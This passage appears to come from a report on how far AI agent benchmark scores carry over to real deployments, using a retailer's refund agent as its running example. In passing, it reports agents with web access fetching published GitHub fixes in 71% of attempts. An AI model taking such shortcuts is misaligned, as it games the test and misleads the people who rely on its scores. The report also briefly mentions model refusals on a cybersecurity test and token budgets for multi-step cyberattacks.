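| Problem statement and nothing else | 64.2% | 2.5% |
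| Problem statement, alone or with slight context | 88% | 7% |
| Desired behaviour (bug reports only) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce (bug reports only) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Software environment (bug reports only) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (feature requests only) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The style also differed. 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark tasks were formal. One would expect this because the benchmark's tasks began as issues written for other developers, often using a template.

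### The same task with less information

These shares don't show whether the missing information matters, because a capable agent might work out the desired behaviour from the code. To test this, Kim and colleagues built 381 task families, 192 of them bug fixes and 189 feature requests. The versions within a family share the same code and reference solution, and differ only in their wording and the information they give.

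To make a family, Kim and colleagues had a language model sort the original text into the categories above without rewriting it. They could then drop any category and have the model rephrase the rest in a casual style, keeping code and error messages intact. One task from the Django web framework was reduced to a single sentence asking for a "skip-checks" option on a particular command. For the main comparison, they chose one version per family so that the mix matched the real requests. About three-quarters of the chosen versions contained only the problem statement, and the rest added a little context.

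They ran seven models three times on each set, using the same simple harness. Every model solved fewer tasks when the requests were realistic. The solve rate fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with drops ranging from 4.0 for MiniMax M3 (34.1% to 30.1%) to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (53.9% to 45.9%). The average drop was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests.

The order of the models hardly changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, and the other models stayed in the same order. It overtook Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had both started within a point of it, so a small shift was enough to move it ahead. The change still matters to a buyer choosing among the three, because MiMo V2.5 Pro cost about 6.5 cents per task and Qwen3.7 Plus about 16.

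To find out which information mattered, Kim and colleagues ran four of the models on further versions of the requests, removing one category at a time. Rewriting the full request in a casual style made no consistent difference. For bug fixes, removing the other context, the environment and the steps to reproduce lowered success by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour then lowered it by another 8.0 points, and the fall was similar for all four models. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered success by 3.4 points on average, but most of the evidence comes from one model, whose success fell by 7.1 points.

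This suggests an easy remedy for a software team, which is to have the agent or the request form ask what should happen instead. A retailer could similarly ask customers whether they want a refund, a replacement or a repair. The study didn't include returns, so whether asking would help as much with refunds is a guess.

### What the modest fall supports

This result is fairly good news for generic tests, because the models kept about 86% of their original success rate on average even though real requests looked very different from the benchmark's. A team would have been wrong to discount SWE-bench scores entirely because real developers don't write tidy bug reports. METR's adjusted gap between test scores and maintainers' verdicts was 24 points, though with other models. A software team with time to check only one difference should probably check the standard of success rather than the wording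 of requests.

The fall on the whole benchmark may be smaller still. Kim and colleagues could use only tasks that had every category of information, in some cases after adding the environment details themselves, so shortening these requests could remove more information than shortening most others. Some of the fall may also come from the grader. SWE-Bench Pro normally gives agents a list of the requirements that its tests check, and a shortened request can omit some of them while the tests still check them. An agent that fixes the bug in another reasonable way will then fail, whereas a real user might accept the fix or ask for a small change.

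Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models available, which might cope better or worse. More importantly, they changed only the text of the request and kept the projects, tools and tests the same. A deployment may change those too.

An earlier study, *Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also rewrote benchmark issues to resemble what developers type to an agent. According to Kim and colleagues, the rewriting changed several properties of each request at once. If a rewritten request is shorter, more casual and leaves out the desired behaviour, any or all of these changes could have caused a fall in success. The result can still be a good estimate of the total effect if the buyer's requests resemble the rewritten ones. But a team whose users write casually but thoroughly can't tell from it whether to expect any fall. The 6.4-point fall in *RealSWE* also combines the effects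 of wording and information, and only the additional runs make it possible to attribute most of it to information.

Benchmarks built directly from real sessions, such as the coding company Cursor's private CursorBench, use authentic requests, but their tasks and code also differ from those in public benchmarks. A lower score might therefore mean only that the tasks are harder.

Real requests may also contain wrong information, which *RealSWE* did not test. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but mistaken suggestion to existing benchmark tasks, such as a confident guess that named the wrong file as the source of the bug. On SWE-bench Verified, this lowered five models' success rates by 9% to 21% of their original values. GPT 5.5 fell from 80.5% to 64.0%. On τ²-bench, where the simulated customer had a mistaken idea of what would solve the problem, the relative drop was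 11% to 37%.

These figures come from a stress test in which every request contained bad advice. If only a tenth of a team's requests did, and GPT 5.5's success rate on those requests fell by as much as in the test, its overall success rate would fall by less than two points. The retailer should therefore also label each request by whether the customer believes something false about the order or the policy. If many do, the τ²-bench result is a serious warning.

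### What poor coverage of occupations proves

*RealSWE* compared only bug fixes and feature requests because those are what SWE-bench contains. They made up 27% of the first requests in *RealSWE*'s snapshot. In the larger dataset, Baumann and colleagues found that the most common specific purpose of a prompt was to understand existing code (18.2%), ahead of routine version-control work (12.6%). A test in which every task ends with a patch provides little evidence of how well an agent does either.

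Wang and colleagues looked for similar gaps across the US labour market. They gathered 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total and sampled 10,288 of the tasks. A language model matched each sampled task to fields of work and to skills in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. People who checked a sample of the matches mostly agreed with them.

The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the matched examples and law for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues class 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks as digital. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of the skills, but many tasks involved finding information or working with computers, and few involved interacting with other people.

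This is strong evidence against a sweeping claim, such as that an agent near the top of the popular benchmarks is good at office work in general. Each benchmark may still measure its own subject well. SWE-bench reaches only 13.0% of the fields, but its omission of law doesn't matter to a team that wants bugs fixed. The gap in coverage also doesn't show that agents would do badly at the missing work, since general skills may carry over. Wang and colleagues note that programming is useful in many other fields.

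A field counts as covered if the test has even one matching task, so a test can have good coverage and still represent little of the work in each field. Wang and colleagues distinguish tasks that are relevant to a job from tasks that are representative of it, and point out that many benchmark tasks are simplified versions of real work. For example, a task about one invoice is relevant to accounting, but passing it doesn't show that an agent can close a company's books.

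National employment is also the wrong standard for a single buyer. A benchmark that perfectly matched the US workforce would contain very few refund requests, so it would suit the retailer poorly. τ-bench is not among the 43 benchmarks, and even if it were, comparing it with national employment would not show how well it covers the retailer's queue.

### Separate a changed mix from new kinds of task

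A single number can summarise how far two sets of requests differ, but it can hide the most important distinction. A common measure is total variation, d = ½ Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of category i in the two sets. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have no category in common.

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare public benchmarks with 76,155 work sessions in which one organisation's employees used OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands. The distance was 0.804 for SWE-bench, 0.971 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 1.000 for OSWorld and for WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. Lv and colleagues explain that a distance of 1.000 means only that the tasks fall outside the categories they defined for OpenClaw, not that the tasks are unrealistic. A company whose staff spend the day in web browsers might well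 find WebArena the closest of the four.

A distance below 1 can mean that the benchmark and the shop have the same kinds of request in different proportions, or that the benchmark lacks some kinds the shop receives. Suppose a benchmark is 90% returns and 10% exchanges, and a shop receives 10% returns and 90% exchanges. The distance is 0.8. The buyer can correct the score by weighting the result for each kind of request by its share of the shop's requests, although the result for exchanges will rest on few tasks. Now suppose the benchmark is all returns, and the shop receives 20% returns and 80% lost-parcel claims. The distance is again 0.8, but reweighting can't help because the benchmark has no results for lost-parcel claims.

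Both differences appear in the figures from Shi and colleagues. The mix of tasks differs, because bug fixing is more common in SWE-bench than in real use. SWE-bench also lacks some broad categories of request. Every labelled SWE-bench task was some form of programming, compared with 53.1% of the labelled real requests. The other 46.9% included running tasks and retrieving information.

Whether a request is a new kind of task depends on how finely the retailer divides its categories. A lost-parcel claim, for example, is new only if the retailer distinguishes it from other refunds. A practical rule is to treat a request as new if resolving it takes an action, a source of information or a policy rule that no benchmark task requires. To settle a lost-parcel claim, the agent may have to read a courier's tracking record and decide whether to believe it, which an ordinary return doesn't require.

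Suppose that, by this rule, 140 of the retailer's 200 sampled requests are of kinds the benchmark contains, and that the agent would succeed on 73% of those, the rate the retailer calculated after regrading. Its overall success rate would be 51% if it failed all 60 of the other requests and 81% if it succeeded at all of them. Rerunning the benchmark can't narrow that range, but trying the agent on a few dozen of those 60 requests would.

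## Compare the tools, the harness and the operating limits

The 73% was measured in a simulated shop whose functions never time out, with a simple harness and a limit of 30 actions. The retailer will change all three, so the agent may score differently even on the kinds of request the benchmark contains.

A score measures the model and its harness together, so *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) writes it as S(m, c, j), the result of model m in harness c under grader j. A leaderboard usually fixes c and j and lists the results by model, so readers easily mistake S for a property of m alone. The score also depends on the environment, including how the tools behave, which machine runs the work and whether the data can change.

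Before it runs anything, the retailer can write down these conditions for both the test and its own deployment. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Harness Card" that covers most of them. The retailer can add hardware details and the state of the data to complete the list.

| Condition | What to record for both | A difference that could matter (illustrative) |
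|---|---|---|
| Tool interfaces and errors | Names, inputs, outputs and error messages | The order lookup returns 20 orders at a time |
| Permissions | What the agent may read or change, and what needs approval | Refunds over $200 wait for a supervisor |
| Retries | Whether code or the model repeats a failed call | A payment call times out after the money has gone, and a retry pays twice |
| Context length and memory | How much text the model can receive, and how the harness shortens it | A long complaint leaves no room for the refund policy |
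| Budgets | Limits on steps, time, tokens and the length of one response | Customers leave after a minute |
| Hardware | Machine type and how busy it is | Replies slow down after a sale |
| Data | A frozen copy or a live system | A customer cancels on the website during the conversation |

A single permission, such as web access, can make an agent's score useless. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first ran coding agents with web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. A company with a new bug has no published fix to fetch, so scores from such runs would be of little use in predicting whether an agent could fix it.

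### A benchmark on which a script nearly tied the best models

ComtradeBench, which Zhang, Motaali and colleagues audited, is the clearest example of a harness hiding the differences between models. It tests whether an agent can extract trade records from an unreliable data service. The agent must download every page of a table, retry when the service fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records.

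In the original harness, fixed code did nearly all the work. It retried failed requests, went through the pages, removed unwanted rows and submitted the result, while the model chose a few values, such as which query to run. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a rule-based script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader also mistakenly gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

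To separate the two problems, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran seven models on the task with duplicate records, five times each in two harnesses. They graded every attempt with both the original grader and an accurate one that compared the submitted records with the truth. In the original harness, all seven models submitted identical records, so they tied under either grader. In the second harness, which left every decision to the model, four models scored 1.000 under the accurate grader, GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero.

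The models also differed in reliability in a larger run with eight models and five tasks. GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same average score (0.930 and 0.924), but GPT-5's worst attempt scored zero and Haiku's scored 0.787.

Suppose a buyer sees the original tie and picks Llama-3.3-70B because it is cheap. If the buyer's harness leaves retries and submission to the model, the agent may fail completely. Another buyer, whose software already handles those steps, would be right to choose the cheap model and might ask whether a model is needed at all. Results from the original harness are a fair measure of what each model achieves with that much help, but a poor measure of what it can do alone.

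The second harness also measures more than judgement. With some help from the harness, Llama fetched about 83% of the records. Without help, it had to write out every record itself, and it submitted an empty result. That result is a poor reason to mark Llama down if the buyer's agent never needs to copy out long tables. The evidence is also from a single, rather artificial benchmark.

According to Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, a score can be read as a model's ability only if the harness leaves to the model every decision that the benchmark claims to test (D_claimed ⊆ D_model). The retailer can adapt this by listing the decisions in a refund and noting whether code or the model makes each one, in the test and in the shop. The list might include whether to repeat a timed-out payment call, open the second page of a customer's orders or check for an earlier refund. If code makes a decision in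 the test but the model makes it in the shop, the score is no evidence of how well the model will make it.

One study tested three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. Changing only the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267, and GPT-4o tied Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness but came last in another. However, each model attempted 15 tasks once per harness, so a difference of 0.267 amounts to four tasks, and chance could easily produce a spread that large.

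### How much the choice of harness usually matters

Estimates of the harness's effect vary widely, partly because researchers compare very different sets of harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Moving from the barest harness to the fullest raised success rates by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models differed by at most 5 points within any one harness. But a large harness effect was likely, because they had chosen models with similar coding scores and the barest harness had no retries and no way to shorten a long history.

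Harnesses that people actually use differ much less on average. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five such harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. Average success ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. A model could still do noticeably worse in a particular harness. In Claude Code, Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below its own average. That gap is similar to the 11 points between two products running the same model in the benchmark AlphaEval. GPT-6 Astra, the overall leader, scored 55.4% in Claude Code and at least 62.4% in each of the other four harnesses.

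Some apparent harness effects are noise between runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on 45 hard coding tasks and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did repeating a run, while switching the model changed 26%.

They also found exceptions. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with the model Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. Of OpenCode's attempts, 34 ended that way, and 33 of those failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above one rival, so it isn't always the worse choice for a buyer.

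The harness can affect cost and consistency more than the success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on AI research tasks, found that changing the harness barely affected a model's best result in three attempts but affected its average more. A customer gets one attempt, so the average matters more to the retailer.

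*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses. Weaker models varied more across harnesses on a lenient measure of success, but not on the rate of full credit. A strong model therefore may not work equally well in every harness. Switching from one mature harness to another will probably lower the retailer's score by less than ten points, but the retailer should check the particular pairing of model and harness it plans to buy.

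### Code that passes until the server starts

*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) also found a fairly small harness effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5% of the 53 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line. In their makers' harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% (in Codex) and Claude Opus 5 solved 69.8% (in Claude Code). The larger gap is only three tasks, which is weak evidence against Claude Code, but a buyer can't assume that a model will do better in its maker's harness.

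The environment made a much larger difference. The 53 tasks come from changes to SGLang, open-source software that runs language models and answers users' requests. For 19 of them, hidden tests start a real server, load a model and send it requests from outside. The other tests check parts of the program and how they work together.

Williams and colleagues graded the same 627 patches with and without the live-server tests. Including them lowered the pass rate from 69.4% to 45.9%, so about a third of the patches that passed every other test failed these. In a task that added support for the model Gemma 4, this happened to 16 of 33 patches.

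Any extra tests will catch some extra failures, so not all of the 23-point drop is specific to live serving. Williams and colleagues checked this on 12 tasks by comparing the effect of removing live-server tests with that of removing an equal number of other tests. An average of 16.1 more patches passed without the live-server tests, compared with 8.0 without the other tests, so the live-server tests seem to catch about twice as many failures. However, the difference in pass rate was only 2.1 points, with an interval from -0.5 to 4.3.

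Among the tasks that ran on a graphics processor, agents also scored 20.8 points lower when the software had to keep information between operations, and 29.0 points lower when operations overlapped. Only six tasks tested overlapping operations, and they may have been harder for other reasons. Still, a refund agent works under both conditions, because a customer can cancel an order on the website while the agent is processing its return. A test that runs one conversation at a time, on a database that nothing else changes, can't reveal failures caused by this kind of overlap.

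### Results that change with the machine

Hardware matters most when success depends on speed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied three benchmarks in which agents try to make software run faster. Each task comes with a reference patch meant to speed up the code. They reran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google cloud machine, and applied each benchmark's own rule for a valid speed-up.

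The patches met the rule in all 12 reruns for 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. The standard is strict because one slow rerun disqualifies a patch. In GSO, 91 of the patches made the program faster every time, and most of the failures were patches that sped it up by less than the required amount, usually 1.2 times. The problem in SWE-Perf is more basic, because its median reference patch changed the running time by only 0.03%, which ordinary variation between runs can easily hide.

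A company that wants faster software should therefore measure the agent's patches on its own servers. The machine matters less for most other work, and Chen and colleagues got usable results from all but six of the 740 patches. The processor doesn't affect whether a refund is correct, but the retailer should time the agent at its busiest hours, because customers may not wait for a slow answer.

### When the benchmark understates the agent

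An agent can also perform better in deployment than in the test. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which obstacles in the test, not the model's limits, lowered scores. In many evaluations, errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks. Researchers at Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the standard harness lacked. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it had underestimated some models on another cybersecurity test because the grader counted their refusals to continue as failures.

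Tight budgets have a similar effect. Kirgis and colleagues cite Folkerts and colleagues' 2026 study of multi-step cyberattacks, in which each tenfold increase in tokens, up to 50 million, improved agents' performance by roughly the same amount. If that amount is b points, an agent tested with 1 million tokens and used with 50 million would gain log₁₀(50) × b, or about 1.7b points. Treating the low-budget score as the most an attacker could achieve would therefore underestimate the danger.

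A refund may take only a dozen steps, so a larger budget might make no difference to the retailer. The retailer can check by counting how many benchmark attempts ended at a limit. SWE-Serve allowed 350 steps and 210 minutes, and only 2.4% of the main attempts failed by reaching a limit. If all of them had succeeded, the average score would have risen by 2.4 points.

An access barrier in a test makes the score too low only if the deployment lacks that barrier. Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that block automated visitors, hinder agents in web tests. If the retailer's agent reaches a courier's records through a direct connection, it will avoid these barriers and may do better than its score. But if it has to use the courier's public website, the low score may be realistic.

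Changes to live websites can also lower scores, as they did in OSWorld. In Online-Mind2Web, another test that uses real websites, over half the tasks changed within a year. A frozen copy of the websites would prevent this but would also remove changes that the agent has to handle in deployment.

### One harness for every environment

A buyer could avoid some of these mismatches by using a harness that works unchanged in both the test and the deployment. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built one on OpenAI's Codex and ran it with the same code, prompts and tools on visual puzzle games (ARC-AGI-3), mazes (AGI Maze) and Terminal-Bench.

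Rodionov then changed one instruction, telling the agent to stop and report when it was unsure. A script, not a person, replied to the reports, and it only reminded the agent of its goal and told it to continue. Average scores on the puzzle games rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did, and scores on the mazes rose in seven of eight comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, the score changes ranged from -1.5 to +2.25 points.

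A harness designed for the puzzle games still scored about 18 points higher than the improved general harness with GPT-5.5, and 7 points higher with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Rodionov closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap by letting a script restart the game after a loss, although the general agent already had the rule for restarting. The better-performing versions also used more tokens, so extra computation may explain part of their advantage.

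This suggests that a general harness makes test results easier to apply to a deployment, but can perform worse than one with a little code written for that deployment. The retailer might gain more from a script that always checks for an earlier refund than from more instructions telling the model to check.

### Separate the harness from the tools

If the agent does worse in the retailer's setup, the retailer needs to know whether to blame the harness or the tools. It can find out by running the same model on the same benchmark tasks, first in two harnesses and then in one harness with two sets of tools. These results are invented:

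| Harness | Tools | Tasks passed out of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's | Benchmark's | 98 (85%) |
| Retailer's | Benchmark's | 95 (83%) |
| Retailer's | Retailer's | 82 (71%) |

For the last row, the retailer's developers put the simulated shop's data behind functions that behave like the retailer's own, with the same field names, page sizes, error messages and timeouts. The requests stay the same, the program can still check the database, and no real customer is at risk. The model version, context length and overall time limit should also stay the same in every row. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, treats prompts, retry rules and output limits as part of the harness, so these should change when the harness does.

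Here the agent completes three fewer tasks with the new harness and 13 fewer with the new tools. To judge whether such differences are real, the retailer should also rerun each setup unchanged. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as it did on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the difference between two single runs on 115 tasks has a standard error of about √(0.13/115), or 3.4 points. The retailer would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 9.4 points. The three-task loss could easily be noise, but the 13-task loss, at 11 points, probably isn't. Averaging four runs of each setup would roughly halve the standard error and the detectable difference, provided that reruns differ only by chance.

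The effect may differ for another model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, so a retailer with two candidate models should fill in the table for both.

The retailer can then use the records of the attempts to decide what to fix. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attempts that ended normally with something to grade, whether or not the agent solved the task, from those that did not. If most of the newly failed tasks stopped after a timeout in the order system, the retailer should improve how the harness handles timeouts. If the agent finished normally but refunded the wrong item, the retailer should look at what the tool returned and how the model interpreted it.

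The retailer can use the same records to make a rough estimate of the effect of a shorter time limit. If 10 of the 82 successful attempts took longer than customers will wait, counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 71% to 63%. The true rate might be somewhat higher, because an agent that knows about the limit may work faster.

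## Compare the users and the workflow

Even after the retailer connects the benchmark to its own tools, a language model simulates the customer, and nobody checks or finishes the agent's work. In the shop, the customers are real people, and staff check or finish the agent's work. The behaviour of both groups affects how often the agent succeeds and how much staff time each success takes.

### How a language model plays the customer

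In the original τ-bench, Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the customer. Its prompt contains the task's instruction, such as the one about Mei Davis, and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. The conversation ends when GPT-4 produces a stop marker. GPT-4 words its replies differently on each run, so repeated runs test whether an agent can handle the same request in different wordings.

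This only works if each instruction leads to exactly one correct end state. If an instruction didn't name a payment method, the simulated customer might choose PayPal on one run and a credit card on the next, and only one of those runs could match the target database. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each draft instruction, rewrote anything ambiguous and ran it again. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that rarely or never succeeded. That made the grading more reliable, but it also produced customers who know exactly what they want and what they will accept instead, whereas real customers often decide during the conversation.

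### People in the customer's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. Each person read the task's instruction, chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2, then filled in a survey. The same agent also attempted the tasks with each of 31 language models playing the customer.

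The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. It did worse with four models that developers had fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following complex role-playing instructions. A buyer can't correct a benchmark score by subtracting 14 points, because the size and direction of the gap depend on which model played the customer.

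People wrote shorter messages than GPT-4o and gave information later. Of their messages, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% contained a polite expression, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, had to try again when the agent couldn't find the account, and later wasn't sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. When something went wrong, GPT-4o was quicker to suggest another approach, while people tended to be blunt.

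Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, but they didn't test which of the differences between people and simulators lowers success, and a simulator can behave quite unlike people and still give a realistic success rate. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people overall in behaviour, task outcomes and survey answers. The best, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3. Yet across easy and hard tasks, the agent's success rates with that simulator were as close to its rates with people as the rates for different groups of people were to each other. A buyer who only wants to forecast the success rate might do well with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the simulator.

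Telling a simulator to act more like a person does not reliably make it more realistic. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, but it also expressed too much uncertainty. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its task outcomes matched those with human users less closely.

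### Customers and the grader disagreed

The survey asked users whether the agent had completed the task. Users rated 70.6% of the conversations that the program had failed as successful, and 33% of those it had passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program passed 63.6% of all conversations, so its results must have differed from the users' ratings in nearly half of them, even though both success rates were about two-thirds. Some of these differences may come from correct refusals, which the program passes but a disappointed customer may not count as a success.

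Neither verdict is enough for the retailer. A customer may not notice that the refund went to the wrong card, and may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids. The program can't detect whether the customer understood what happened. Errors in the program probably explain only a small part of the disagreement on retail tasks, since Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts overturned only about a tenth of the retail verdicts they reviewed. The users seem mostly to have applied a different standard, so the retailer should both check its database and ask customers.

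A simulated customer's survey answers can't replace those of real users. GPT-5.1, acting as the customer, rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did on a three-option scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again and slightly lower ratings for task completion.

The participants were role-playing, which limits how far these results apply to real customers. Someone who has actually lost $200 may explain the problem more carefully than a person paid to pretend, or may be much angrier. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations that a GPT-5 judge rated as good role-play. This removes careless participants, but perhaps also some who were confused in the way real customers are. In a check on 51 conversations, the judge rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

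The people talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the simulation with an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators came out in roughly the same order, but that doesn't show how people would have fared with that agent. 89% of the participants gave English as their primary language, so we can learn little from the results about customers who write in a second language.

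### Success rates for different groups of customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. The researchers compared white American participants who mostly spoke Standard American English with Black American participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

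The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with African American Vernacular English speakers. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the researchers could recruit only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers in that age group. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Among people aged 18 to 34, the rates were 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya.

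Race and dialect coincided in the American sample, so the study can't show that dialect itself caused the difference. The agent made one kind of mistake more often with the African American Vernacular English speakers, taking a required action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of their conversations, compared with 25.2% for the other group. Newer agents may have narrowed the gap.

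The retailer wouldn't see such a gap between groups in an average success rate. It would need about 300 independent conversations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 50.6% and 39.4%. A busy refund queue can supply that many.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated customer, and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. These judgments help diagnose failures, but the retailer shouldn't use them to excuse its agent. The agent has to serve customers who misread a question or forget part of their request, and a good agent can catch some of these mistakes by asking customers to confirm the details.

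### Hard tasks and regression to the mean

Seshadri and colleagues measured how well the simulator predicted the results with people. They ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, which gave each task a simulated success rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. They then chose three tasks at each of these six levels and calculated a calibration error:

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

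Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with the simulator, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. E is zero if the simulator's rate matches the human rate at every level. Because the formula uses absolute differences, an overestimate on easy tasks can't cancel an underestimate on hard ones.

The error was 15.1 percentage points for the American participants overall, 11.7 for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English speakers. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks that had succeeded in three of the five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

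Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones when chance helped produce them. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 30% with a simulated customer, it will still fail all five attempts 17% of the time (0.7⁵), which puts the task in the 0% level. If the agent later succeeds 30% of the time with people, the simulator will look badly wrong even though the true success rate is the same with both.

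To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose a task's true success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Tasks with k successes in five runs then have an average true rate of (k + 1)/7, which is 14% for tasks with no successes and 86% for tasks with five. Even a simulator that matched people perfectly would then have a calibration error of about 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 that the researchers found. The effect would be smaller if many tasks have a true success rate of 0% or 100%.

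Seshadri and colleagues later told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, and 11 moved to a different level. Under the same assumption, about 11 would move if they reran the tasks without changing anything, so chance may explain the changes. The researchers instead take them as a sign that estimates of difficulty are sensitive to the prompt.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain all of the results. It predicts a 57% success rate for tasks that succeeded in three of five runs, well above the 39.0% that people achieved, although the shortfall could be partly chance because only three tasks were at that level. It also doesn't explain why the agent did worse with African American Vernacular English speakers, since both groups drew their tasks from the same 18. New simulated runs that weren't used to choose or sort the tasks would separate the simulator's errors from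 this effect. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they set each task's difficulty by averaging over all their simulators.

### The human time an agent uses

The best evidence on how checking and correcting an agent's work affects a team's output comes from software development.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%.

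Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In separate preliminary trials, agents working alone could often build the core of a task in some of these projects but left out documentation and tests. An agent can therefore do much of a job but save an expert little time if finishing its work takes nearly as long as doing the whole job.

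These results are specific to developers who knew large, mature projects very well, and the models are now old. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, the saving was 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to newer agents.

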